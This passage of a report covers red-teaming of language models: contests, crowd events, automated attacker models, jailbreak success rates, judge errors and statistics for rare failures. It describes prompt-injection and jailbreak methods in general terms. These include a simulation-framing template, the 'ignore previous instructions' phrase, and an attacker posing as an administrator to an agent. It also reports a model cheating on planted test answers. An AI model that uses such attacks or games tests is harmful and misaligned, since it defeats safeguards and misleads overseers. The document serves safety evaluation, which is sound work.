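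One contest participant also found the prompt-injection equivalent of a universal jailbreak, a single template that presented the agent's surroundings as a simulation. The participant used it to write 63 nearly identical attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without this participant, the contest might not have revealed the weakness.

The main reason to prefer contests to a fixed set of attacks is that contestants, like real attackers, keep adapting their methods to each target, as CAISI explains in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Gray Swan ran five more rounds between January and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection AI. In October, Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection, according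 to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026).

### What the crowd at DEF CON found

Prize contests attract people already good at breaking models. By contrast, the 2023 event at DEF CON, which the White House backed, was open to any attendee willing to queue. Leading AI companies supplied their models, as Mislove (2023) explained for the White House in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*.

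According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with eight models in two and a half days. They could choose among 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or to do a sum wrong. They submitted 6,384 conversations they believed had succeeded, and graders accepted 2,702, or 42 per cent.

Success varied widely by topic. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reported that graders accepted 76 per cent of submissions on faulty maths, 61 per cent on false geography and 20 per cent on excuses for human rights abuses. Contestants left out conversations they knew had failed, so these figures are not the share of all attempts that succeeded.

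Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, the best-known trick at the time, failed in all 580 tries. Asking a question with a false premise worked much better. For example, one contestant asked how Qatar being the biggest iron producer had affected the world economy. Qatar is not a significant producer, but the chatbot wrote about the country's large reserves of ore.

A team of security specialists might well have overlooked this, because such a question doesn't have to come from an attacker. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints a summary in which the organisers warn that innocent users can lead a model to the answer they hope for in the same way.

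The event could not show which products were safer. According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, the organisers agreed with the developers to hide the models' names and to wait six months before disclosing flaws. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with extra safeguards, so the pooled rates do not describe any product in use.

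In 2024, the organisers changed the design so that everyone tested the same model, OLMo, and a flaw counted only if the model departed significantly from its published documentation. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, explains that participants also had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to cause the failure. A panel from OLMo's safety programme judged the reports and paid bounties, according to *To Err is AI* (2024). The event was less spectacular, but a developer can do more with a failure when there is an estimate of how often it happens.

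### Who does the attacking

Most crowdworkers can tell when a reply is insulting, but far fewer can tell whether instructions for making a weapon would work. Ganguli and colleagues did not know which of their workers could, and proposed asking outside organisations with the relevant expertise to attack the models.

Skill at attacking models is different from knowledge of a subject, and people with unexpected backgrounds can have it. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the best attacker on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. On Gray Swan's leaderboard for the 2025 agent contest, five people tied for first place with exactly 924 breaks each, which suggests that they had run out of targets.

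Attacking agents now takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and Fredrikson says fewer people are both able and willing to do it. A falling success rate across contests could therefore mean stronger models or less skilled attackers. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, in which vetted attackers under confidentiality agreements sometimes work on models without guardrails.

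Language and culture affect the judging as well as the attacks. At a trial run at Howard University, the organiser from AI Village lacked the cultural background to grade several entries. In one DEF CON challenge, participants tried to find harmful behaviour that a model showed in another language but not in English. The challenge drew 414 conversations, about 2 per cent of the total, too few to compare one language with another.

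Microsoft is trying to widen the range of attackers through its External Red Team Alliance, which works with universities, researchers and regional experts (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*). This could help with languages and settings that the company's own staff don't know, provided the regional experts also help decide what counts as harm.

### Working conditions and overlooked users

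Red teamers inside a company may face pressure not to break a model, whereas contestants win money for doing so. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work for companies, universities and government projects. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, when a serious finding would require expensive changes. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that they should let the defenders win. Another tester's managers ordered his team to stop after it had broken into a weather prediction system and paused its sensors.

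Some testers worked from lists, including a specialist who received four to five thousand sensitive keywords and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online retailer said the firm aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry because it expected regulators to pursue the least compliant firm.

Ren and colleagues asked whom the testing was meant to protect and got vague and inconsistent answers. Few of the testers had drawn on research with users, and advice from professionals did not always make up for this. For example, psychologists advised on a therapy chatbot, but their standard questionnaires confused or annoyed people when a chatbot delivered them.

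In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia and Oguine (2026) found a similar problem through 22 interviews with people who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets. The interviewees' way of thinking about risk led them to overlook the setting, the type of interaction and the particular user. Evaluations that rely on a dataset with these omissions have the same gaps, so a model can do well on the test without anyone having checked how it treats, say, a confused elderly user.

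Most of the companies in the Chinese study gave red teamers no formal psychological support. One interviewee said that labelling harmful content for hours was mentally exhausting. At another company, managers gradually moved women onto work with AI-generated pornography after men had complained or left. That account comes mainly from one of the two women in the sample, so it is evidence that this happens, but it doesn't establish how common it is.

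By contrast, the crowdworkers of 2022 mostly enjoyed the task, and nobody at DEF CON asked for the therapist the organisers kept on call. But both groups chose their own topics and could stop when they liked, unlike an employee with a quota of graphic images. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares the strain on red teamers to that on content moderators and adds that red teamers also have to imagine harm themselves. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) recommends more secure employment and a routine for stepping out of the attacker's role after each session.

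### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model changes what people can do, rather than whether people can make it misbehave, as a contest does. Earlier public studies of this kind, including OpenAI's with GPT-4, had mostly tested planning and finding information. In this study, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

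The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, and participants had no human guidance. Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a gene therapy virus in place of a dangerous one. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

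The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but with so few successes its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

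Finer measures suggest a modest benefit. In growing human cells, 69 per cent of participants with models succeeded, against 55 per cent of those without. That difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Those with models also finished about six days sooner, and their group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the fact because completion rates were so low, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

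The same models had done very well on written biology tests, but in the laboratory they often supplied wrong DNA sequences, which a novice may not know enough to notice. Four in ten people with access to models never uploaded an image to one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would both hinder a real attacker. It also gave participants only four hours of training in using the models, which were much less capable than today's. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

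### From success rates to risk

A contest can prove that a weakness exists and rank models that faced the same attackers, but it does not measure how often real attacks will succeed. Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for.

In another respect the rates are too low. The 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 is a share of all attempts, including those that failed before an attacker found one that worked. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A criminal could search for attacks in private and then use only those that had succeeded.

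A contest also does not show whether a forbidden answer would have helped anyone. The laboratory trial addresses that question, but its models ran without classifiers, so it does not show whether a novice could have got the same help from a public product. To estimate the risk of a release, a developer would need both kinds of result for the same model and some idea of how many people would try to misuse it.

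Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest included several models that their developers had not yet released. The laboratory trial, by contrast, took eight weeks, during which OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. Its results appeared six months after the last session. At that pace, a developer deciding on a release will usually have to rely on laboratory evidence about older and weaker models.

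## Experiments with automated attackers

A model that attacks other models can make thousands of attempts within days, which is fast enough for a developer to test the model it is about to release. Typically, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge, usually a third model, scores the answer. In the simplest version, the attacker then writes a new prompt without using the result. In most recent versions, it receives the answer and the score and revises its prompt. A developer can also use the scores as rewards to train the attacker, so that it begins later tests with better tactics.

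### The loop in its early form

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind experiment that used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to attack a chatbot that ran on the same model. The researchers prompted the attacker with the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, and it generated half a million questions. A classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7 per cent, as offensive.

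The researchers could search for a different harm by changing one line of the attacker's instructions. When the attacker asked for phone numbers, 3,206 of the chatbot's 100,000 replies contained one, and in one case the chatbot gave a hospital's number as its own.

They then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, using the classifier's score as the reward. The best-scoring version drew offensive replies more than 40 per cent of the time, but 78 per cent of its questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot answered badly when asked what it would do if it were invisible, so training rewarded the attacker for repeating that question.

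Reinforcement learning makes an attacker more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Once one kind of question works, the attacker produces it more often, earns more reward for it and gets less practice at other kinds. A thousand different failures earn the same reward as one failure repeated a thousand times. Perez and colleagues limited this loss of variety by penalising the attacker for drifting from its original way of writing, but a stronger penalty also led to fewer successful attacks.

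### Adding novelty to the reward

An automated attacker can even get stuck on prompts that do not work. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker to draw toxic text from GPT-2, a small early model, and also rewarded it for varying its prompts. About 31 per cent of the outputs were toxic, compared with less than 1 per cent when GPT-2 wrote unprompted. Without this reward for variety, the prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the outputs were toxic.

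OpenAI developed the idea further. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, first had a language model write thousands of specific goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge. The attacker then made several attempts in a row at each goal. In general form, its reward for attempt *t* was

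*R*(*t*) = *S*(*t*) × *N*(*t*), with *N*(*t*) = 1 − (highest similarity between attempt *t* and any earlier attempt)

where *S* is the judge's score for success, from 0 to 1. To measure similarity, a program turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists. In one version, the researchers removed the part of those numbers that reflects the topic, so the attacker had to change its tactics and could not just swap one crime for another. They also multiplied in a penalty for length, because the attacker could otherwise make a prompt look new by padding it.

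Because the terms are multiplied, the attacker cannot make up for failure on one with a high score on another. A nonsense prompt with a novelty of 0.9 and no chance of success earns nothing, whereas it would earn 0.9 if the terms were added. A prompt that always works but is 95 per cent similar to an earlier one earns only 0.05.

Beutel and colleagues tested automated attackers on GPT-4 Turbo. An untrained attacker succeeded 1 per cent of the time, with a diversity score of 0.24. When rewarded only for success, it succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but its diversity fell to 0.02. Adding a reward for novelty raised diversity to 0.15, with a success rate of 86 per cent. In these figures, an attack counted as successful if it triggered a general content filter. The attacker had mostly learned to trigger that filter, and it achieved the specific goal it had been given only 3 per cent of the time.

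*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's newest automated attacker, a model trained mainly to find prompt injections. Its training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. The target models train at the same time and learn to resist its attacks. In early trials with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the researchers made its attacks more varied by giving it many targets with different weaknesses. When they took attacks that had worked on one of nine targets and replayed them on the others, the attacks often failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to probe each target and adapt.

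A trained attacker model can also pursue goals it was not trained on. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports this for an attacker built from an ordinary safety-trained model, so a developer does not need to start with an uncensored model.

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models of different ability in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They first fine-tuned the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples so that the models would not refuse to attack. Each attacker then had up to 25 tries at each of 50 forbidden requests, using several published methods, and the researchers kept the best method's result. They measured general ability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

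Models with higher scores were both better attackers and harder targets, and the gap between the two scores predicted success well. To describe the relationship, the researchers converted scores and success rates to log-odds, logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Their median line across targets is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

When the two scores are equal, the formula predicts a success rate of about 31 per cent. Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human red teamer would score 89.8 per cent on the exam. The formula predicts that this person would succeed on 64 per cent of requests against a target that scores 80 per cent, on 11 per cent against one that scores 95, and on 2 per cent against one that scores 98.

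If the trend holds, people who attack models only by talking to them will find fewer weaknesses in each new generation, and their failure to find any will be weaker evidence of safety. The trend would also make deployed models easier to break whenever someone releases a stronger open-weight model that can serve as an attacker. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems after each such release.

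The forecast for human attackers is the least certain, because an exam score is a rough measure of skill at manipulation, and a person can learn from one attack to the next or use an automated tool. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores on social science questions than with their scores on science and engineering, which hints that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge. Safety training also matters. Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, though later Llama models did not.

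GPT-Red is harder for the theory to explain. It began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and after training it succeeded in many more test scenarios than GPT-5.5 did with the same opportunity to practise on the target. There is no sign that its general ability rose nearly as much. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model is safe just because it outscores current attackers.

### Three Claude models and four kinds of attack

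Attacker models much smaller than their targets can also get past safeguards. Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence used uncensored open-weight Qwen models, with 27 and 32 billion parameters, to attack Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), uses four families of attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories.

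In tree search, the attacker writes several versions of a prompt and develops only the promising ones. In iterative refinement, it rewrites a prompt after each refusal. Persuasion attacks reframe the request once, for instance by appealing to authority, with no feedback from the target. The last family disguises the request in a fixed way, such as by encoding it or splitting it into pieces.

A judge scored answers during the attacks. Every apparent success then went to a panel of five models from five companies, and Franco counted it only if at least four of them rated the answer harmful. These are the shares of attempts that the panel confirmed:

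| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement (incomplete runs) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Fixed disguises hardly work any more. Almost 47,000 attempts against each model produced 80 successes on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. Attacks that adapt to the target did much better, and when tree search succeeded, it usually took only a step or two.

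Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three models, but it did worst on the two families that all three faced. Attacks succeeded against it 8.19 per cent of the time, compared with 5.76 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 2.72 per cent for Fable 5. Part of the difference comes from how often each model answered. Fable 5 returned nothing to 44 per cent of these attempts, Fable 5.1 to 24 per cent and Opus 4.8 to 9 per cent. Among the attempts that got an answer, tree search succeeded at similar rates against Fable 5 (9.7 per cent), Opus 4.8 (10.1 per cent) and Fable 5.1 (12.1 per cent). Returning nothing is a real safeguard, but the study included no harmless requests, so the rate of false positives is unknown.

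Among answered attempts, persuasion still succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 (9.5 per cent) than against Fable 5 (0.7 per cent). Franco reads this as a real step backwards, but Fable 5.1 faced a newer Qwen attacker than the other two models did. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised success in both attack families by about the same amount. However, an attacker that writes better may well gain most where it has only one try. Rerunning Fable 5 against the newer attacker would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

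The models were also weakest in different categories. Opus 4.8 had its highest rate, 26.7 per cent, on phishing and ransomware; Fable 5 had its highest, 21.7 per cent, on misinformation; and Fable 5.1 had its highest, 45.6 per cent, on psychological manipulation. A company choosing among them would learn more from the rate in the category closest to its own use than from the overall rate. All the figures come from tests that reached the models directly through a programming interface, without the extra filters and monitoring that a finished product may have.

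The panel confirmed only 15.5 per cent of the apparent successes of iterative refinement against Opus 4.8. If Franco had relied on the first judge, the attack's reported success rate would have been about 49 per cent instead of 7.66 per cent.

### How judges distort the attack success rate

When real successes are rare, a judge that seldom makes mistakes can still overstate the number of successes. Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts, of which 100 succeed. The judge catches 90 per cent of the successes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the failures. It flags 288 attempts in total, made up of 90 real successes and 198 of the 9,900 failures, so only 31 per cent of the flagged attempts are real successes. The measured attack success rate is 2.88 per cent, while the true rate is 1 per cent.

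The share of successes that a judge catches is its sensitivity, and the share of failures it correctly passes over is its specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both from a sample of answers that people have also labelled. A researcher can then correct the total:

true rate = (reported rate − share of failures wrongly flagged) ÷ (sensitivity − share of failures wrongly flagged)

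In the example, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, the right answer. But a small error in the judge's measured error rates can change the estimate a lot. If the share of wrongly flagged failures in the labelled sample had been 2.5 per cent instead of 2, the estimate would have dropped from 1 per cent to 0.43 per cent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends confidence intervals for the judge's error rates, and warns against using one model's correction for another, because the judge may handle their answers differently.

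Real judges make errors of about this size. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight common judges on the same answers from two older Llama models. One author had labelled 1,040 of the answers by hand and found 48 successes. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, caught 45 of them and wrongly flagged 20 of the 992 failures. About 69 per cent of its flags were correct, far more than in the example, because almost 5 per cent of the attempts had succeeded. If only 1 per cent had succeeded, the same error rates would have made about 32 per cent of its flags correct.

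The choice of judge could also change which model appeared more vulnerable. The human labels showed little difference between the two Llama models. One classifier gave attack success rates of 4.4 per cent for Llama 2 and 1.9 per cent for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5 and 7.7 per cent. The classifier had missed many fake news stories and fake reviews, and the moderation tool had flagged refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or other weapons.

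Some disagreements come from different definitions of harm. If a model asked for fake news writes an absurd story about pirates, it has complied, but the story could hardly mislead anyone. A judge that looks for compliance will count this as a success, while one that looks for likely harm will not. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Many of the rest used the definition that came with someone else's dataset or classifier. The hand labels also reflect one person's judgement, so they are only a reference point.

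For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers in Munich and Montreal compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges' average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. By contrast, Wan and colleagues' eight judges agreed unanimously on 928 of 1,040 answers. The results differ largely because the Munich and Montreal team labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Judges do poorly on doubtful cases, which include most of the successes. In Wan and colleagues' data, 39 of the 48 real successes were among the 112 disputed answers.

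The more attempts an attack makes, the more a judge's mistakes inflate its measured success rate. One method in *A Coin Flip for Safety* tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request and counts as successful if the judge flags even one answer as harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for wrongly flagged answers. They recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

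An inaccurate judge also misdirects the attacker's training. Casper and colleagues tried to make GPT-3 produce false statements, using a judge trained on an existing set of true and false claims. The attacker learned to write toxic nonsense, which the judge reliably classed as false. The researchers then had people label 20,000 of GPT-3's statements and added a category for those that were neither true nor false. With a judge trained on these labels, the attacker wrote about US politics instead, a subject where false claims are common. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) describes a system that trains the judge alongside the attacker and target, so that the judge's criteria can adapt as the other two change.

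A judge's quality matters less when the judge only guides a search. Panfilov and colleagues swapped judges of different ability inside one attack and found that the share of requests broken within 25 tries hardly changed. Stronger judges were better only at picking out the most promising prompt. A developer can therefore use a cheaper, weaker judge during the attack, as long as a more careful one does the final count.

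A panel is more careful, but its members can share blind spots. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong. Franco's panel used much stronger models, and they disagreed widely. GPT-6 Astra Pro upheld 66.5 per cent of the apparent successes, while Gemini 3.8 Flash upheld 20 per cent. For tree search and persuasion combined, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 is 10.39 per cent if one vote out of five is enough and 1.37 per cent if all five must agree. With a threshold of one or two votes, Opus 4.8 replaces Fable 5.1 as the weakest model. Fable 5 is the strongest at every threshold, so that finding is safer. Franco has not had people check a large sample of the panel's decisions.

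### What automation finds and what people find

Automated attackers are good at finding failures that nobody thought to look for, if a judge can recognise them. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases most likely to make the chatbot's replies offensive, and 37 of them did not appear in an earlier collection of conversations with paid human attackers. Of the human attackers' opening questions, 36 per cent were offensive, compared with at most 19 per cent of the attacker model's, so the model was more useful for finding innocent questions that lead to bad answers. Asking a large number of questions also helps to find rare failures, such as the 821 cases in which the chatbot repeated a run of 13 words that occurred only once in its training data.

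Automated attackers now do well on some of the work that human contestants do. Wallace and colleagues tested them against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from Gray Swan's late-2025 prompt injection contest. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human attackers when it had to write an attack without testing it first, and GPT-Red did substantially better than either. The comparison with people is loose. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that contestants range from experts to beginners who submit the same thing repeatedly, so an average understates what a skilled person can do.

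GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent running a vending machine business in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 to sell for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

But people had chosen the machine, set the three goals and built the simulation. Wallace and colleagues note that humans may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. Panfilov and colleagues give earlier examples, such as putting a request in the past tense or spreading it over several turns. Automated systems had not produced these tactics on their own, but the tactics worked on many models once people discovered them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) likewise describes manual red teaming as critical for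 finding new kinds of attack.

In their study of Chinese organisations, Ren and colleagues asked 15 red teamers about automated tools. Eleven had high hopes for such tools but did not rely on those available. One objected that recognising harmful content often takes human thinking. The interviews predate GPT-Red, which may have resolved doubts about whether a machine can attack well. The objection still applies, because a person must decide what counts as harm before GPT-Red can search for it.

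## What a passed test says about later use

Red teamers search for behavior that people have defined as harmful, which gives the developer a count of failures. One confirmed failure proves that the model has a flaw, but a count of zero may mean either that the flaw is absent or that it is too rare for a test of that size to catch. A popular model will also handle far more conversations after release than testers tried.

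### The rule of three

Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share *p* of conversations and that a tester runs *n* of them. If the conversations are independent, the chance that the model behaves well in all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the less likely such a clean result becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which it would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

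(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, if a model gets through 3,000 trials without failing, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1 per cent. At that rate, ten million similar conversations would contain about 10,000 failures.

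The true failure rate may be far lower than the bound, or zero. The bound only means that a model with a failure rate above 0.1 per cent would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every trial. A bound ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. To bring it down to one failure in ten million conversations, a developer would need 30 million trials without a failure.

With one failure in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.16 per cent, only slightly higher than the 0.1 per cent with none. The failure is valuable mainly because engineers can study it and look for others like it.

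The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If a tester runs 30 prompts 100 times each and sees no failures in the 3,000 results, up to about 10 per cent of all prompts of that kind could still reliably cause a failure, because the tester tried only 30 different prompts. The rule also assumes that the judge misses nothing; if the judge overlooks a third of the failures, the bound rises by half. The hardest condition to meet is that the trials resemble the conversations people will have with the released model.

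OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports zero rates of misbehaviour on several tests, which should be interpreted cautiously. In one test, OpenAI took the hardest problems from a set of hacking puzzles and planted a second answer in the surrounding test equipment. Taking that answer would be cheating. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted answers in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is strong evidence of improvement on this kind of task, but OpenAI cautions that it does not prove Astra would respect every boundary in real use, because the test involved only two planted services and unusually difficult puzzles.

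Other tests put the models in simulated workplaces. Astra caused no service disruptions without a confirmation policy, which tells a model when to stop and ask for approval. With the policy, it caused them in 0.3 per cent of cases. The policy is unlikely to make a model more disruptive, so it is more plausible that the test without it missed a rare failure by chance.

To apply the rule of three, readers need to know the number of trials. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card left out even the number of test items for OpenAI's internal benchmark of false statements.

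### Repeated attempts and determined attackers

If an attack works 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent in 100 independent tries and 95 per cent in 300. By the rule of three, an attacker whose tries each succeed with probability *p* needs about 3 ÷ *p* tries for a 95 per cent chance of success. A low success rate per attempt therefore offers little protection against someone who can automate the attempts, unless the developer notices and blocks the account.

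Some developers now report results over several attempts. Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 prompt injections selected from its 2026 contests. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5 per cent chance that at least one of 15 attempts on a scenario would succeed, compared with 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's test of jailbreaks over several turns, a model passes only if it withstands every attempt in the attacker's budget.

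Extrapolating from 15 attempts to 100 is hard. If every attempt in every scenario had the same chance of success, a success rate of 8.5 per cent over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6 per cent per attempt and 45 per cent over 100. If the successes all came from a few scenarios in which the attacks always work, the rate over 100 attempts would still be 8.5 per cent. A developer could show which case applies by publishing the rate for each scenario as well as the average.

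These calculations assume that the attacker keeps drawing attacks of the same quality. The rule of three describes an average, but a determined attacker learns from each refusal and searches for an exception. Suppose that one prompt in ten million reliably defeats a model's safeguards. A tester drawing 3,000 prompts at random would have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it. Ordinary users would almost never type it, so the average failure rate would be negligible. But an attacker who found it could use it every time and share it with others. In Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, one contestant reused a single template in 21 scenarios.

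A random sample with no failures, however large, is weak evidence that a model will resist deliberate misuse. A more informative measure is how much skill, time and access the best available attackers used before they succeeded or gave up.

Tests made of difficult prompts have the opposite bias as predictors of ordinary use. OpenAI builds its "challenging prompts" tests from real conversations in which its earlier models did badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a test can show that one model handles hard cases better than another, but it doesn't measure how often those cases come up.

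### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

If a tester tries each prompt once, a prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks the same as one that it always refuses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences in refusal rate to predict failures that a test has not yet produced.

Researchers first measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They can estimate this by asking the same question many times. They can also choose a harmful answer in advance and read off the probability that the model assigns to its words, which takes less computation. Many queries that seem harmless to ask have a small chance of producing a bad answer.

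The researchers then look at the queries with the highest probabilities. A bigger set of queries will usually contain a worse one, and the increase follows a regular pattern. If *P*(*n*) is the elicitation probability of the worst query among *n*, the pattern is

ln(−ln *P*(*n*)) ≈ *a* − *b* × ln *n*

where *a* and *b* are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as record floods, predicts this pattern under fairly general conditions. In practice, it means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln *P* by the same fraction.

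For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 0.01 per cent probability of failure and the worst of 1,000 has a 0.1 per cent probability. −ln *P* has then fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, which is three quarters of its earlier value. Multiplying by three quarters twice more gives 5.18 for 10,000 queries and 3.89 for 100,000, or probabilities of 0.56 and 2.1 per cent. The developer would probably have seen no failures after asking each of the 1,000 queries once, but would have reason to expect that the first 100,000 would include a query that fails about one time in 50.

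The method can also forecast the chance that at least one answer will be bad when users ask *n* different queries once each:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

This is the repeated-attempts formula with a separate probability for each query. Jones and colleagues found that the probability of at least one query working could be high even when no single query was likely to work, because many small chances add up.

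To check the forecasts, the team had a model without safety training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the results for 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the predictions with the actual results. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the versions of those models from before safety training.

The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time. This rose to 86 per cent when the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. Across all settings, the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten worst, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were also too low 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the main method. Low forecasts are more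 dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers generated whole answers and checked them for a key word. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and 75 per cent of them were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. But an answer that contains the key word may still be useless to an attacker.

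Jones and colleagues also used the method to plan a red-teaming exercise. Given a fixed budget, a red team could buy many attacks from a cheap attacker model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecast picked the better option 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options' success probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79 per cent of the time.

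Those tests covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, and the method's accuracy beyond that is unknown. A forecast from 1,000 test queries to ten million conversations would exceed that limit by a factor of ten. The same generator produced the test queries and the later ones, so the experiments changed only the number of queries. They did not include attackers who adapt or users who start asking for different things. The models are long out of date, but a developer can apply the method to a new one with only a set of realistic queries and enough computing power to run them repeatedly.

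### Replaying users' conversations to a new model

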